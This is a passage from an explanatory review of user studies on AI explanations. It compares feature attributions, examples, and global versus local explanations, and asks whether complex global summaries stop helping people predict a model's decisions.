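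People also like explanations that feel easy. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people best understood the explanations that felt easy, but those explanations also misled them most. They found counterfactual examples harder and thought these examples lacked detail.

Preferences can still be partly informative. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people liked plain-language explanations best and performed better with them than with maps of important features. But people who preferred the maps didn't perform best with them, so asking each person what they liked wouldn't have identified the explanation that helped them most.

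Conversely, Rong and colleagues describe an experiment in which explaining how an algorithm works internally improved people's demonstrated understanding of it but did not significantly change how well they thought they understood it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they can explain the way something works, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original experiment, by Rozenblit and Keil. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question about each mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

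Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. The average drop was about half a standard deviation, according to a later estimate. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The traditional explanation for why people overestimate their understanding is that they mistake a general idea of how something works for detailed knowledge. Many people know that pulling the slider closes a zip, and think they understand zips until they have to describe what happens to the teeth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know something because they can easily look it up. An explanation that stays on the screen could have the same effect.

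Gaviria and Corredor tested whether the illusion grows when people have less attention to spare. They asked 255 students to rate their understanding of historical events, some of them under time pressure and while doing demanding memory tasks. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory tasks overestimated their understanding more, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

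Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature attributions produce the same illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. They trained a model made of 100 decision trees, which voted on each case, on seven features of real loan requests. People saw a table of 16 requests with the model's estimate of each borrower's risk of missing a payment. Cells were coloured using SHAP values, with red for features that raised the estimate and blue for features that lowered it. People could load more requests or invent their own to see what the model would predict.

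Forty people took part on video calls with a researcher, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also knew the effects of particular values and how features might interact.

| Average self-rating | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
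| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. In six, people placed a borrower's risk in one of five ranges, and in the other two they picked which of three loan requests had the highest or lowest risk. People who took part with a researcher got an average of 2.85 right and people online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought. By the end, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

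Writing down how the model worked made people more cautious only when a researcher was present. Those people spent almost 11 minutes on it, while people online spent less than 7. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to yourself corrects the illusion only if you put in enough effort.

Six people also described their thoughts as they explored the table. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then found a request that broke this rule. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some remembered simple rules, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature also affected the prediction.

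This can easily happen with the lender's changed model. Someone who has read applicant A's attribution can name all three features and may feel that they know how the lender decides. They would still predict the wrong decision for applicant D, because they don't know how the model combines the features.

The study can't show whether the attributions improved people's predictions, because nobody took the test before seeing them. The final drop in ratings could also partly reflect disappointment with a low score. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they got five of the eight questions right.

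The experiment covered only attributions, but examples may cause a similar illusion, since self-ratings also fell slightly in HIVE, which tested prototypes as well as heatmaps.

People may be better at judging their individual answers than their overall understanding. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations that highlight parts of a bird. With the researchers' own method, people's confidence averaged 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones on a four-option scale. However, higher confidence doesn't always mean better overall performance. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, people who took part online were more confident in their predictions than those who took part with a researcher, but their answers were further from the model's.

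### Do newer experiments agree?

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared attributions and examples more directly. The researchers randomly assigned people to see feature importance scores, single counterfactual examples, counterfactual ranges or no explanation. People then saw the features of new cases without the model's predictions or any explanations. Only the ranges significantly improved both model understanding and demonstrated trust compared with no explanation. The researchers didn't confirm the benefits that earlier studies had found for single counterfactual examples.

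This study supports the finding by VanNostrand and colleagues that ranges work better than single points, and it includes a group without explanations, which theirs lacked. But it isn't clear evidence for examples, because a range such as "approved with an income of 48 thousand or more" covers many applicants at once and so works more like a rule than a case.

The result for importance scores seems to conflict with LIME's gain in the study by Hase and Bansal, possibly because LIME's weights show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, which importance scores may not. Whether people can still see the explanation during the test could also matter. In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people lost much of the benefit of an attribution chart once it disappeared. LIME's gain on the income task combines results from the forward test, in which students had to remember the explanations,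 and the counterfactual test, in which they could still see them.

Other recent experiments study one form at a time or combine them. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of describing a model, and people have to both predict its output and find a change to one feature that would alter it. *Comparables XAI* (2026) adds a trace of adjustments between an example and the case that people want to understand. For applicant A, the lender could start with the similar applicant it refused, who earned 42 thousand, had missed one payment and had spent two years in the job:

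15 points − 1 for earning 2 thousand less + 2 for one more year in the job = 16 points

This attribution compares the applicant with a real applicant instead of an average one. It shows which differences between the two matter and by how much, which an example alone can't do. The researchers report that people valued it and gained a more accurate understanding. People were also willing to consider hypothetical cases closer to their own than the real examples were, but trusted them somewhat less.

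In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) found that the most similar examples aren't always the most useful. They showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the researchers expected them not to know. Each digit came with a model's prediction, which was wrong half the time, and three training examples of the predicted digit. People then judged whether the prediction was correct.

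One group saw the examples closest to the digit in question. The other saw examples that were typical of the predicted class in the areas that mattered most to the model. The researchers identified these areas with LIME and a global importance method. The typical examples looked less like the digit in question, but people who saw them were better at spotting mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the correctness of wrong predictions at 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the other group. Both groups rated correct predictions at about 4.3.

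A likely reason is that when a model mistakes a 4 for a 5, the closest examples are unusual 5s that look like 4s. These make the mistake seem reasonable, whereas typical 5s make it obvious. Examples were probably so popular in the study by Jeyakumar and colleagues because they closely resembled the input, but that resemblance can also hide a model's errors. However, Ford and Keane tested whether people could recognise mistakes, not whether they could predict the model's output for a new digit.

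## Is a global explanation easier to understand than a local one, and does showing both help?

The two 2020 experiments compared attributions with examples but did not test global explanations. In experiments that do, whether global or local explanations are easier to understand depends on the task. A local explanation is shorter, and people make fewer mistakes about what it contains, but it covers only one case. Few researchers have tested whether people who have seen one can then predict the model's output for the next case.

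### Heart disease models explained in words

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compares global and local explanations directly. The researchers trained four small decision trees, each for patients of one sex and a narrow age range, to predict whether a patient had a high risk of coronary heart disease. They then turned the trees into sentences.

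In one of their examples, the model gives a Mr Bender a high risk. The local explanation is that he has an unhealthy weight and drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, "even if" he isn't a heavy smoker and doesn't have high cholesterol. The global explanation lists every way to get a high risk:

1. The patient smokes heavily.
2. The patient doesn't smoke heavily but has high cholesterol.
3. The patient has neither problem and a healthy weight, but has high HDL, one type of cholesterol.
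4. The patient has neither problem, but has an unhealthy weight and drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day.

It ends by saying that Mr Bender fits rule 4, so it contains the local explanation as well.

The study analysed the answers of 49 people recruited online, most of them under 30. For each patient, they first ticked which of 11 features they expected the model to use. They then saw the prediction and an explanation, ticked the features again and rated the explanation. Both forms came in an easy version, from a tree with six end points, and a hard version, from a tree with nine or ten. The researchers scored the second set of ticks like this:

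error = (features wrongly ticked + features wrongly left out) ÷ 11

| Average, from 0 to 1 | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | .71 | .67 | .72 | .74 |
| Rated completeness | .69 | .63 | .68 | .69 |
| Rated wordiness | .26 | .23 | .56 | .52 |
| Error in naming features | .07 | .13 | .19 | .30 |

An error of .30 means people got more than three of the 11 features wrong. People made significantly more errors with global explanations than with local ones, and with hard versions than with easy ones. Ratings of understanding and completeness didn't differ significantly in any of these comparisons, so people didn't seem to notice when they were making more mistakes.

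The averages hide some strong preferences. Sivaprasad and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort people into three groups by their ratings and scores:

- 11 people strongly preferred local explanations.
- 22 people rated global explanations highest, but with only small differences between the forms.
- 16 people strongly preferred global explanations but criticised the wording.

The researchers conclude that most people, 38 of the 49, favoured global explanations, though more than half of those 38 had only a mild preference. The three groups were formed from people's ratings, so their ratings would tend to differ anyway. All three groups made more errors with global explanations, including the two that favoured them.

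### Did people really understand the global explanations less?

The error scores for global and local explanations measure different tasks. The researchers asked which features had influenced the prediction for one patient. The correct answer was the features on that patient's path through the tree if the explanation was local, but every feature in the tree if it was global. Someone given the global explanation who saw that the patient Mr Bender fits rule 4, and so left out HDL, which appears only in rule 3, would have answered sensibly but lost a mark. In the easy global version, 37 of the 49 people left out HDL. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that people were inattentive or didn't know the medical terms, but the marking could also explain some of these errors.

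A global explanation also has more features to name. Judging by the researchers' counts of each mistake, people seem to have had to tick seven features for each global explanation and four or five for each local one. People missed about 25 percent of the features in the easy global version and 16 percent in the easy local one. In the hard versions, they missed about 41 percent of the global features and 27 percent of the local ones. (These figures assume that at least one person missed each feature.) The global error scores are more than twice the local ones, but the global shares of missed features are only about one and a half times the local shares.

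Part of the remaining gap comes from an odd scoring choice. Each tree covered patients of only one sex, so sex couldn't affect its predictions, but people still lost a mark for leaving it out. With the global explanations, 22 and 23 people left it out, compared with 8 and 13 with the local ones.

The wording caused errors in both forms. The hard versions used "even if" for features that seemed to point the other way, such as a healthy weight in a high-risk patient, and at least about half of the participants left those features out. They may have read "even if he isn't a heavy smoker" to mean that smoking made no difference, although the model had checked it. The two forms also described different trees and patients, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from scope.

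### Which form would help with the next patient?

People rated their understanding by saying how strongly they agreed that they now knew how the model would behave for another patient. Their ratings were about the same for local and global explanations, but nobody had to predict the model's behaviour.

Suppose the next patient smokes heavily. Someone with the global list can see that rule 1 applies and predict a high risk. Mr Bender's local explanation doesn't help, because it covers only people who don't smoke heavily. If the next patient is instead just like Mr Bender but drinks less, no rule on the global list applies, so the model predicts a low risk. Someone with only the local explanation might guess this but couldn't be sure that no other rule predicts a high risk.

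When people can see the list, the global explanation should easily work better, because anyone who follows it correctly will correctly predict the model's output for every patient. It's less clear how well people would do from memory, since those who can't remember which features a tree uses are unlikely to remember how it combines them.

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, came closer to running this test. They trained a model to predict house prices from the number of bathrooms, living area, building grade and age, and explained it with weights, as in the loan formula. Each of 160 people saw one of four kinds of explanation:

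- Global: one set of weights for all houses.
- Local: a new set of weights for each house, calculated with LIME.
- Split: one set for houses under 2,500 square feet and another for larger ones.
- Incremental: one set for smaller houses, plus the changes needed for larger ones. For example, a thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house, and another $120,000 on top of that for a larger one.

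An incremental explanation would suit the lender's changed model. It could show that each missed payment lowers the score by 10 points, plus another 10 for anyone with less than two years in their job. With this and the other two weights, applicant D could correctly work out a score of 12.

For each of 30 houses, people first estimated the price the model would predict, without seeing an explanation. They then saw the explanation, including the price calculated from its weights, and estimated again. Finally, they saw the model's actual prediction. The houses cost about $590,000 on average.

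| Average error in predicting the model's price | Global | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the explanation for that house | $270,100 | $172,600 |
| With the explanation in view | $145,100 | $66,000 |

The global explanation did worst in both tests. It had the lowest fidelity, because a single set of weights can't show that the model priced larger houses differently from smaller ones. But low fidelity is only part of the reason. If people had simply copied the price from the global weights, they would have been off by roughly $80,000, but they were off by $145,100. They may have noticed that the weights were unreliable and corrected them badly.

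Local explanations had the highest fidelity, but people had trouble applying them to larger houses whose explanations they hadn't seen. Their estimates for these houses were about $105,000 further off than those of people given split or incremental explanations. LIME's weights changed from house to house. In its explanation of one house, a higher building grade lowered the price, and someone who applied that to other houses would have misjudged their prices.

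Bo and colleagues had no group without explanations, and everyone could learn from the 30 actual prices, so it isn't clear how much any of the explanations helped. The result doesn't apply to the heart disease trees, whose global explanations had perfect fidelity. It suggests that a simple global summary of a complicated model can be a worse guide to the next case than a series of accurate local explanations, and that people may do better with a few explanations that each cover a clearly defined group. People rated all four kinds about equally helpful, so ratings alone wouldn't have shown these differences.

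### Adding local scores to a global summary

For image models, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, developed a method that gives global and local explanations in the same terms. It scores concepts that people can recognise, such as stripes, instead of pixels. To find out how a network represents stripes, the researchers collect images with and without them and train a simple classifier to separate the two using the numbers in one of the network's layers. This gives a direction in which those numbers move when an image has more stripes. In one version of the method, the local score is:

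score for stripes = zebra output for the photo − zebra output after removing the stripes direction

If the network's zebra output falls from 0.9 to 0.4, stripes get a score of 0.5 for that photo. The global score is the average of these scores over many zebra photos.

In the study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 photos and predicted whether a network would label each one "zebra". Everyone got basic facts about the network, including some of its training images and how often it recognised zebras. One group got no explanation, another got global scores for six concepts, and the third got those scores plus local scores for each photo.

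| Share of predictions that were correct | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photos | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Photos the network got right | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Photos that people disagreed about | 65% | 58% | 72% |
| Photos the network got wrong | 68% | 68% | 74% |

Each group had between 23 and 28 people. Global scores alone didn't help, and the small drop from 69 to 65 percent could be chance. Adding local scores clearly helped, although the improvement wasn't significant for the 11 photos the network got wrong.

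The local scores partly revealed the answer, much like the red and blue attribution bars. For example, the network didn't label a photo of a donkey-zebra cross "zebra", and the local scores for all six concepts were zero. A participant who saw those zeros had good reason to answer "not zebra" without understanding why the network had decided that.

Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited local explanations. Many photos were borderline, and knowing that stripes usually matter doesn't settle whether a particular donkey is stripy enough. Some participants said they combined the two kinds of score, giving more weight to local scores for concepts with high global scores. But no group saw local scores alone, so the experiment can't show whether the global scores contributed anything to the 82 percent.

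### Are both better than one?

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) studies agents that drive on a simulated motorway or play Pacman. People had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether it favoured speed or staying in the right-hand lane.

The global explanation was a set of short videos of important moments, where:

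importance = expected reward from the best action − expected reward from an alternative

The alternative action was the worst one for the driving agents and the second-best for Pacman. Other participants saw randomly chosen moments. The local explanation was a still image of each moment, with bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected.

The researchers analysed answers from 127 people for driving and 159 for Pacman. In both, people identified priorities significantly better with the bars than with videos alone. Showing important moments instead of random ones helped people who saw videos without the bars, but only in Pacman. It made no significant difference overall to people who had the bars. Combining important moments with the bars may have helped when an agent's priorities were nearly equal, but those results were very uncertain.

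Here, people learned an agent's priorities best from local explanations, even though priorities are part of its overall behaviour, which global explanations are usually meant to convey. This may be because participants could read the answer almost directly from the bars. In an earlier experiment by Huber and colleagues, the local explanation was a heatmap of what the agent focused on, and it added little to a global summary. So an explanation's content may matter more than whether it is global or local.

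Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, tested local, global and combined explanations for a system that recommends computer science papers. The global explanation listed the 80 terms that counted most towards a recommendation, and each local explanation listed two to four terms for a single paper.

In their first experiment, 15 researchers tried the local and global versions in turn, and another 15 used both together. People with both were more confident that they could explain how the system should change to give them better recommendations, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Nine of the 30 participants said they had forgotten about the local explanations or rarely used them, while one said the same of the global explanations.

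A second experiment with 30 people tested understanding more directly by asking them to rank new papers as the system would. One set of recommendations was meant to be about misinformation on social media, but the system had learned to favour papers about coronavirus. Anyone who noticed "covid" in the global list could have expected the system to rank a paper about other misinformation last. But people did about equally well with all three versions. They were slower on this topic with both explanations than with the global one alone, perhaps because they had more to read. That result came from only 22 people, and a follow-up didn't confirm it.

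The participants were already good at judging papers from their titles, so they may not have needed any explanation. Still, Radensky and colleagues provide little evidence that two explanations are better than one, and Hase and Bansal's composite explanation had no clear benefit either.

### Do beginners prefer local explanations?

A local explanation gives the reader less to take in, so it seems to suit beginners. Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods*, tested this at Maastricht University with a survey about a model that decides who gets into graduate school. Of the 60 responses, 60 percent came from people new to AI. Respondents rated four explanations on a seven-point scale for understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and satisfaction. Two were local (LIME and SHAP values for one applicant)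 and two were global (a partial dependence plot and a SHAP summary of the whole model).

The partial dependence plot got the best ratings overall, followed by LIME and then the two SHAP explanations. Beginners liked the plot but not the SHAP summary, so they didn't simply prefer local explanations. People with more experience liked both. Aechtner and colleagues added a written description to each chart, which may have made the plot easier to read. Like the ratings of the heart disease explanations, these ratings measure only perceived understanding, since nobody had to predict whether the model would admit another applicant.

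### "Why this case?" and "What will it do next?"

People may prefer different forms because they are asking different questions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research, suggests that people want to know how a system works while they are learning to use it. Once they are using it, they want to know why it handled a particular case the way it did. Likewise, applicant A has one refusal to contest, while an auditor has to predict many decisions.

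In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts used the EU's data protection law to assess explanations of automated decisions. Some found a global SHAP summary completely unhelpful for understanding the individual decision, while most found local SHAP values at least somewhat helpful. This fits their task, since a ranking of features for all applicants doesn't show which features counted against a particular applicant.

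Local explanations can also help people decide what to do in the current case. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications with advice from an AI. When the advice was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with local attributions as with "model-centric" explanations. But people can decide correctly about an applicant without understanding the model. For the loan applications, the model-centric explanation was an Anchor rule, which explains a single prediction, so only the job applications allowed a comparison of local and global explanations.

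People may wrongly use a local explanation to draw conclusions about the whole model. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) considers adding a warning, for example that an explanation applies only to one patient and doesn't show that glucose matters most for everyone, but cautions that a warning alone may not stop people from generalising. A warning also doesn't supply the missing information, such as the higher penalty that applied to applicant D.

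Showing both forms could supply that information, and people seem willing to use both. When participants in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) saw local and global explanations together, they relied on each about equally often in judging whether to trust a model. That doesn't show that the combination improved their understanding. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), adding a global explanation improved understanding in some studies but only increased people's workload in others.

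The survey suggests that whether global explanations help depends on how easily people can check a prediction for themselves. They helped with predictions from data, such as whether someone will reoffend, where the link between the facts and the prediction isn't obvious. They didn't help when people could read the text the model had classified and reach their own conclusion. The loan model belongs with the first kind of task because applicants know their income and missed payments but can't tell from these how many points the lender takes off.

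## Do global explanations become useless beyond a certain complexity?

A global explanation can be too long or too demanding to use, but experiments haven't found a single level of complexity at which this happens. People who saw all eight weights of a model of apartment prices predicted its output less accurately than people who saw none, yet people applied sets of ten written rules about as accurately as sets of two. In the heart disease study by Sivaprasad and colleagues, the error in naming a tree's features was .19 for trees with six end points and .30 for trees with nine or ten. The larger explanations in these studies were of similar size, but readers had to do different things with them.

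### Why there might be a limit

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. A complex model treats many kinds of cases differently, so a summary short enough to hold in mind has to leave things out or get them wrong. If so, beyond some level of complexity, no global explanation can be both accurate enough and short enough to help.

However, one item can contain a lot of information. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA. Someone who knows the agencies CIA, FBI and NSA has to remember only three items instead of nine.

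A counting argument supports the claim that accurate summaries have to be long. Suppose a lender asks applicants ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a model can approve or refuse each one, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models. But there are only 30¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁴⁹¹, possible summaries of 100 characters using 30 letters and punctuation marks. Almost all of the possible models therefore have no exact summary of that length.

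But almost all of those models also make decisions that look random. A model trained on real borrowers usually follows simpler patterns, such as approving people with high incomes more often. The loan formula covers every possible applicant in one line.

The length of a summary also depends on how much each step can express. Upadhya and Cohen study decision trees that use curves instead of thresholds. They prove that for any number B, there is a pattern for which an ordinary tree needs at least B more branching points than one of theirs. Their proof uses a pattern that switches back and forth as one feature rises. As the number of switches grows, an ordinary tree needs more branching points, while theirs needs only a curve with more bends.

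### What counts as useless?

An explanation is useless for predicting a model's decisions if people predict them no better with it than they would after seeing only some examples of those decisions. This test is demanding because people can learn a good deal from examples.

A summary can fail it by being inaccurate or by being hard to apply. For a model with two possible outputs, let F be the summary's fidelity and r the share of cases in which a reader applies it correctly. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, then:

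reader's accuracy = r × F + (1 − r) × (1 − F)

The last part covers cases in which the summary is wrong but the reader misapplies it and gets the right answer by accident. Suppose the lender summarises a neural network in lists of different lengths, with these invented results:

| Number of rules | Fidelity | Applied correctly | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 98% | 74% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
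| 100 | 97% | 80% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 55% | 55% |

If people can predict 70 percent of the model's decisions after seeing only its outputs, only the list of 1,000 rules is useless. If they can already predict 80 percent, only the ten-rule list helps, because the single rule is too crude and people make too many mistakes with the 100-rule list. Whether a global explanation is useful therefore depends on both its length and how well people can predict the model without it.

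### Two visible weights or eight?

The closest experiments to this test are by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on apartment prices in New York. One version of their model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these weights and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Both versions gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all the typical apartments in the experiments.

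In the first experiment, each of 1,250 people saw the two-feature model, the eight-feature model or no model. The model's weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment. People with a model started with ten apartments, for which they saw the model's prediction and later the actual price. They then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments, and saw its prediction after each guess.

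The groups with hidden weights could still learn about the model from its predictions. They saw ten before the test and more during it, which makes them a good baseline for judging whether the weights were useless.

People who saw two weights predicted the model's prices best, while those who saw eight did worst, even though their explanation was exactly right. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 new people, where they divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical US prices.

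The result for eight weights is less certain than the result for two. The researchers hadn't planned to test it, and they compared the eight-weight group with the other three groups combined, including the two-weight group, which did so well. Their published statistics imply a smaller gap between showing the eight weights and hiding them, about 2.0 standard errors in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least two standard errors about one time in twenty, so the two experiments together are fairly good evidence that showing the eight weights did some harm.

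A likely reason is the amount of arithmetic. To predict the price of one apartment in the test, a reader had to combine eight quantities, including a maintenance fee of $954 and a distance of 0.173 miles from the subway. The weight for the total number of rooms was also negative, to make up for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which may have confused some people. Anyone who did all the arithmetic would still have got the price exactly right, so the explanation could have been very useful to someone with a spreadsheet, even though it was useless to people who were estimating.

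By contrast, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people learned the two weights well enough to use them from memory. In a pilot for a later experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model and its prediction. Those who had seen two weights with earlier apartments made initial estimates closer to the model's predictions than other people did.

The experiments tested only two sizes of explanation, so they can't show where between two and eight the weights stopped helping, or whether the benefit fell suddenly or gradually. They also used only one kind of model and only participants without special expertise.

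### Missing the model's mistakes

Even the two-weight explanation had a drawback. The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model's price is far too high because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment has. After seeing this price, people estimated the apartment's value themselves. Those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its price than those who couldn't, so they corrected less of the mistake.

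The researchers suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. There may have been another reason in the first two experiments, where people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model took the layout into account. Their low guesses stayed on the screen and may have pulled their own estimates down. If so, their estimates were better partly because they understood the model less well.

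In the third experiment, 999 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 800 people, used only the two-feature model and left out the step in which people guessed its prediction. About half the participants saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected less of the model's mistake. With it, people corrected more overall, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

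This problem occurred with only two weights, so it isn't evidence for a complexity limit. It shows that an explanation can help people predict what a model will do while making them less likely to notice its mistakes. The researchers didn't test whether a similar message would help people who see eight weights.

### The cost of an extra rule

Readers of a rule set don't have to do any arithmetic, so they may be able to handle longer explanations, but there must be some limit for someone who reads every rule. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* that a set of 5,000 rules will be much harder to work through than a set of five.

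The sets in their own experiments, about meals and medicines for aliens, were much smaller. One pair of experiments varied the number of lines from two to ten. Another varied the number of cognitive chunks from one to five. A cognitive chunk is a new concept defined from several inputs. For example, the lender could define a "stretched" applicant as someone who has missed a payment and has been in their job for less than two years, and then use the rule "refuse stretched applicants who earn less than 70 thousand".

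Lage and colleagues measured how much longer people took to answer a question correctly as the explanation grew:

| Added to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more option in each rule's recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more cognitive chunk | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more mention of the features in the question | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

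The result for chunks was clear in both settings. After correction for the number of tests, the results for lines and options were each significant in only one setting. The result for repeated features could easily be due to chance.

Going from two lines to ten added about 8 or 9 seconds to response times, while going from one chunk to five added about 24. People also rated explanations with more lines or chunks as harder to use, but the researchers note that participants who finished sooner earned more per hour, which may have affected their ratings. None of these changes in length or chunks significantly affected accuracy.

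People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time than when they used a name for each chunk. The researchers had expected names to help, as they do with CIA and FBI. But a reader who sees "stretched" has to find the definition, check it and return to the rule. Participants also needed every chunk to answer each question, and each name appeared only twice in the rules. A name that shortens fifty rules might save more time than it takes to look up, especially if the reader already knows what it means.

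Longer rule sets may still cause problems even though they had no effect on accuracy. The researchers told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so the extra difficulty may have slowed people down instead of causing errors. In their pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly or within a time limit. A loan officer with thirty seconds per applicant might make mistakes with a rule set that someone with more time could use accurately.

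The screening may also have hidden some difficulties. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed answers from only 367. They gave people two sets of three practice questions and excluded anyone who made a mistake in both sets. They also excluded six people who took more than five minutes over a single question. Many of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid, but others may have found the rules hard to follow. Accuracy might fall sooner in a less selected group.

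Miller's limit of seven items applies to what a reader has to hold in mind at once, which can be much less than the whole explanation. Ten lines of rules exceed seven items, but the rules stayed in view, so people could check them one line at a time.

### Looking up one path

A decision tree takes advantage of this. If each question has two answers, a tree that asks up to ten questions can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points. Written out as a list, that is 1,024 rules with up to ten conditions each. At the rate Lage and colleagues found, a list of that length would add between 17 and 20 minutes to every question:

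- 1,024 × 1.01 seconds ≈ 17 minutes
- 1,024 × 1.17 seconds ≈ 20 minutes

This is a very rough guess, because the longest set in the experiment had only ten lines. People might learn to skim a long list, or they might give up.

Someone who is given the same model as a tree needs to answer at most ten questions to predict a decision. If each question took as long as a line did in the experiment, ten would take 10 to 12 seconds. Doubling the number of end points to 2,048 adds only one question, so a tree could grow very large and still be useful for this task.

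The tree is less helpful to someone who wants to know about many cases at once. An auditor might ask whether the lender ever approves anyone with three missed payments. If the question about missed payments comes near the bottom of most paths, the auditor may have to check hundreds of them, and remembering the tree would be even harder.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with between 3 and 11 end points. People had to classify cases, explain classifications, check statements and discover patterns, and the researchers recorded how long they took and whether they were right. How far down the tree people had to go to answer mattered most. It mattered more than the total number of end points, which developers often use to measure how hard a tree is to understand.

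It is less clear whether people sometimes find larger models easier to understand. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson as evidence that they do, but Piltaver and colleagues report that more complex models tended to be less understandable in the same survey. Either way, the survey measured only perceived understanding, because it asked 50 students to compare pairs of models. The music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues is better evidence that a longer explanation can help, although its groups were very small.

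Developers could test which trees people understand instead of setting a fixed size limit. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments in which people used trees to identify patients who might have cancer and needed more tests. How well people understood a tree was related to its characteristics, so the researchers trained a model to predict understanding and used it to choose between trees. In further experiments, with data on Crohn's disease, choosing trees this way significantly improved both understanding and classification.

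### Are longer summaries more accurate?

The argument for a limit also depends on the assumption that a summary has to be long to be accurate. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that each combined the predictions of 500 decision trees. It compared 12 ways of summarising such a model, using 11 kinds of artificial data and 67 real datasets, and measured a summary's size mainly by counting the questions in a tree or the conditions in a set of rules.

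In the tests with artificial data, one method produced the shortest summaries, with only two to five questions each. As expected from the argument, these short summaries often left out part of the pattern, and for numerical predictions they matched the full model less closely than most of the others did.

But the longest summary was also inaccurate. It came from a method that picks the most typical of the 500 trees and shows it unchanged. In a test where only 8 of 100 features mattered, this tree had 671 questions and matched the full model's predictions worse than any other summary. It also used all 92 irrelevant features, so even a patient reader would have been misled about which features mattered. The summary that matched best in that test, a collection of overlapping rules, used seven of the eight relevant features and none of the irrelevant ones. Even the largest summaries from that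 method had only about a hundred conditions.

A summary can also match a model's predictions while using different features. In one test, the correct answer depended on a combination of two of the 20 features. The summary that best matched the model's predictions poorly matched the features the model used.

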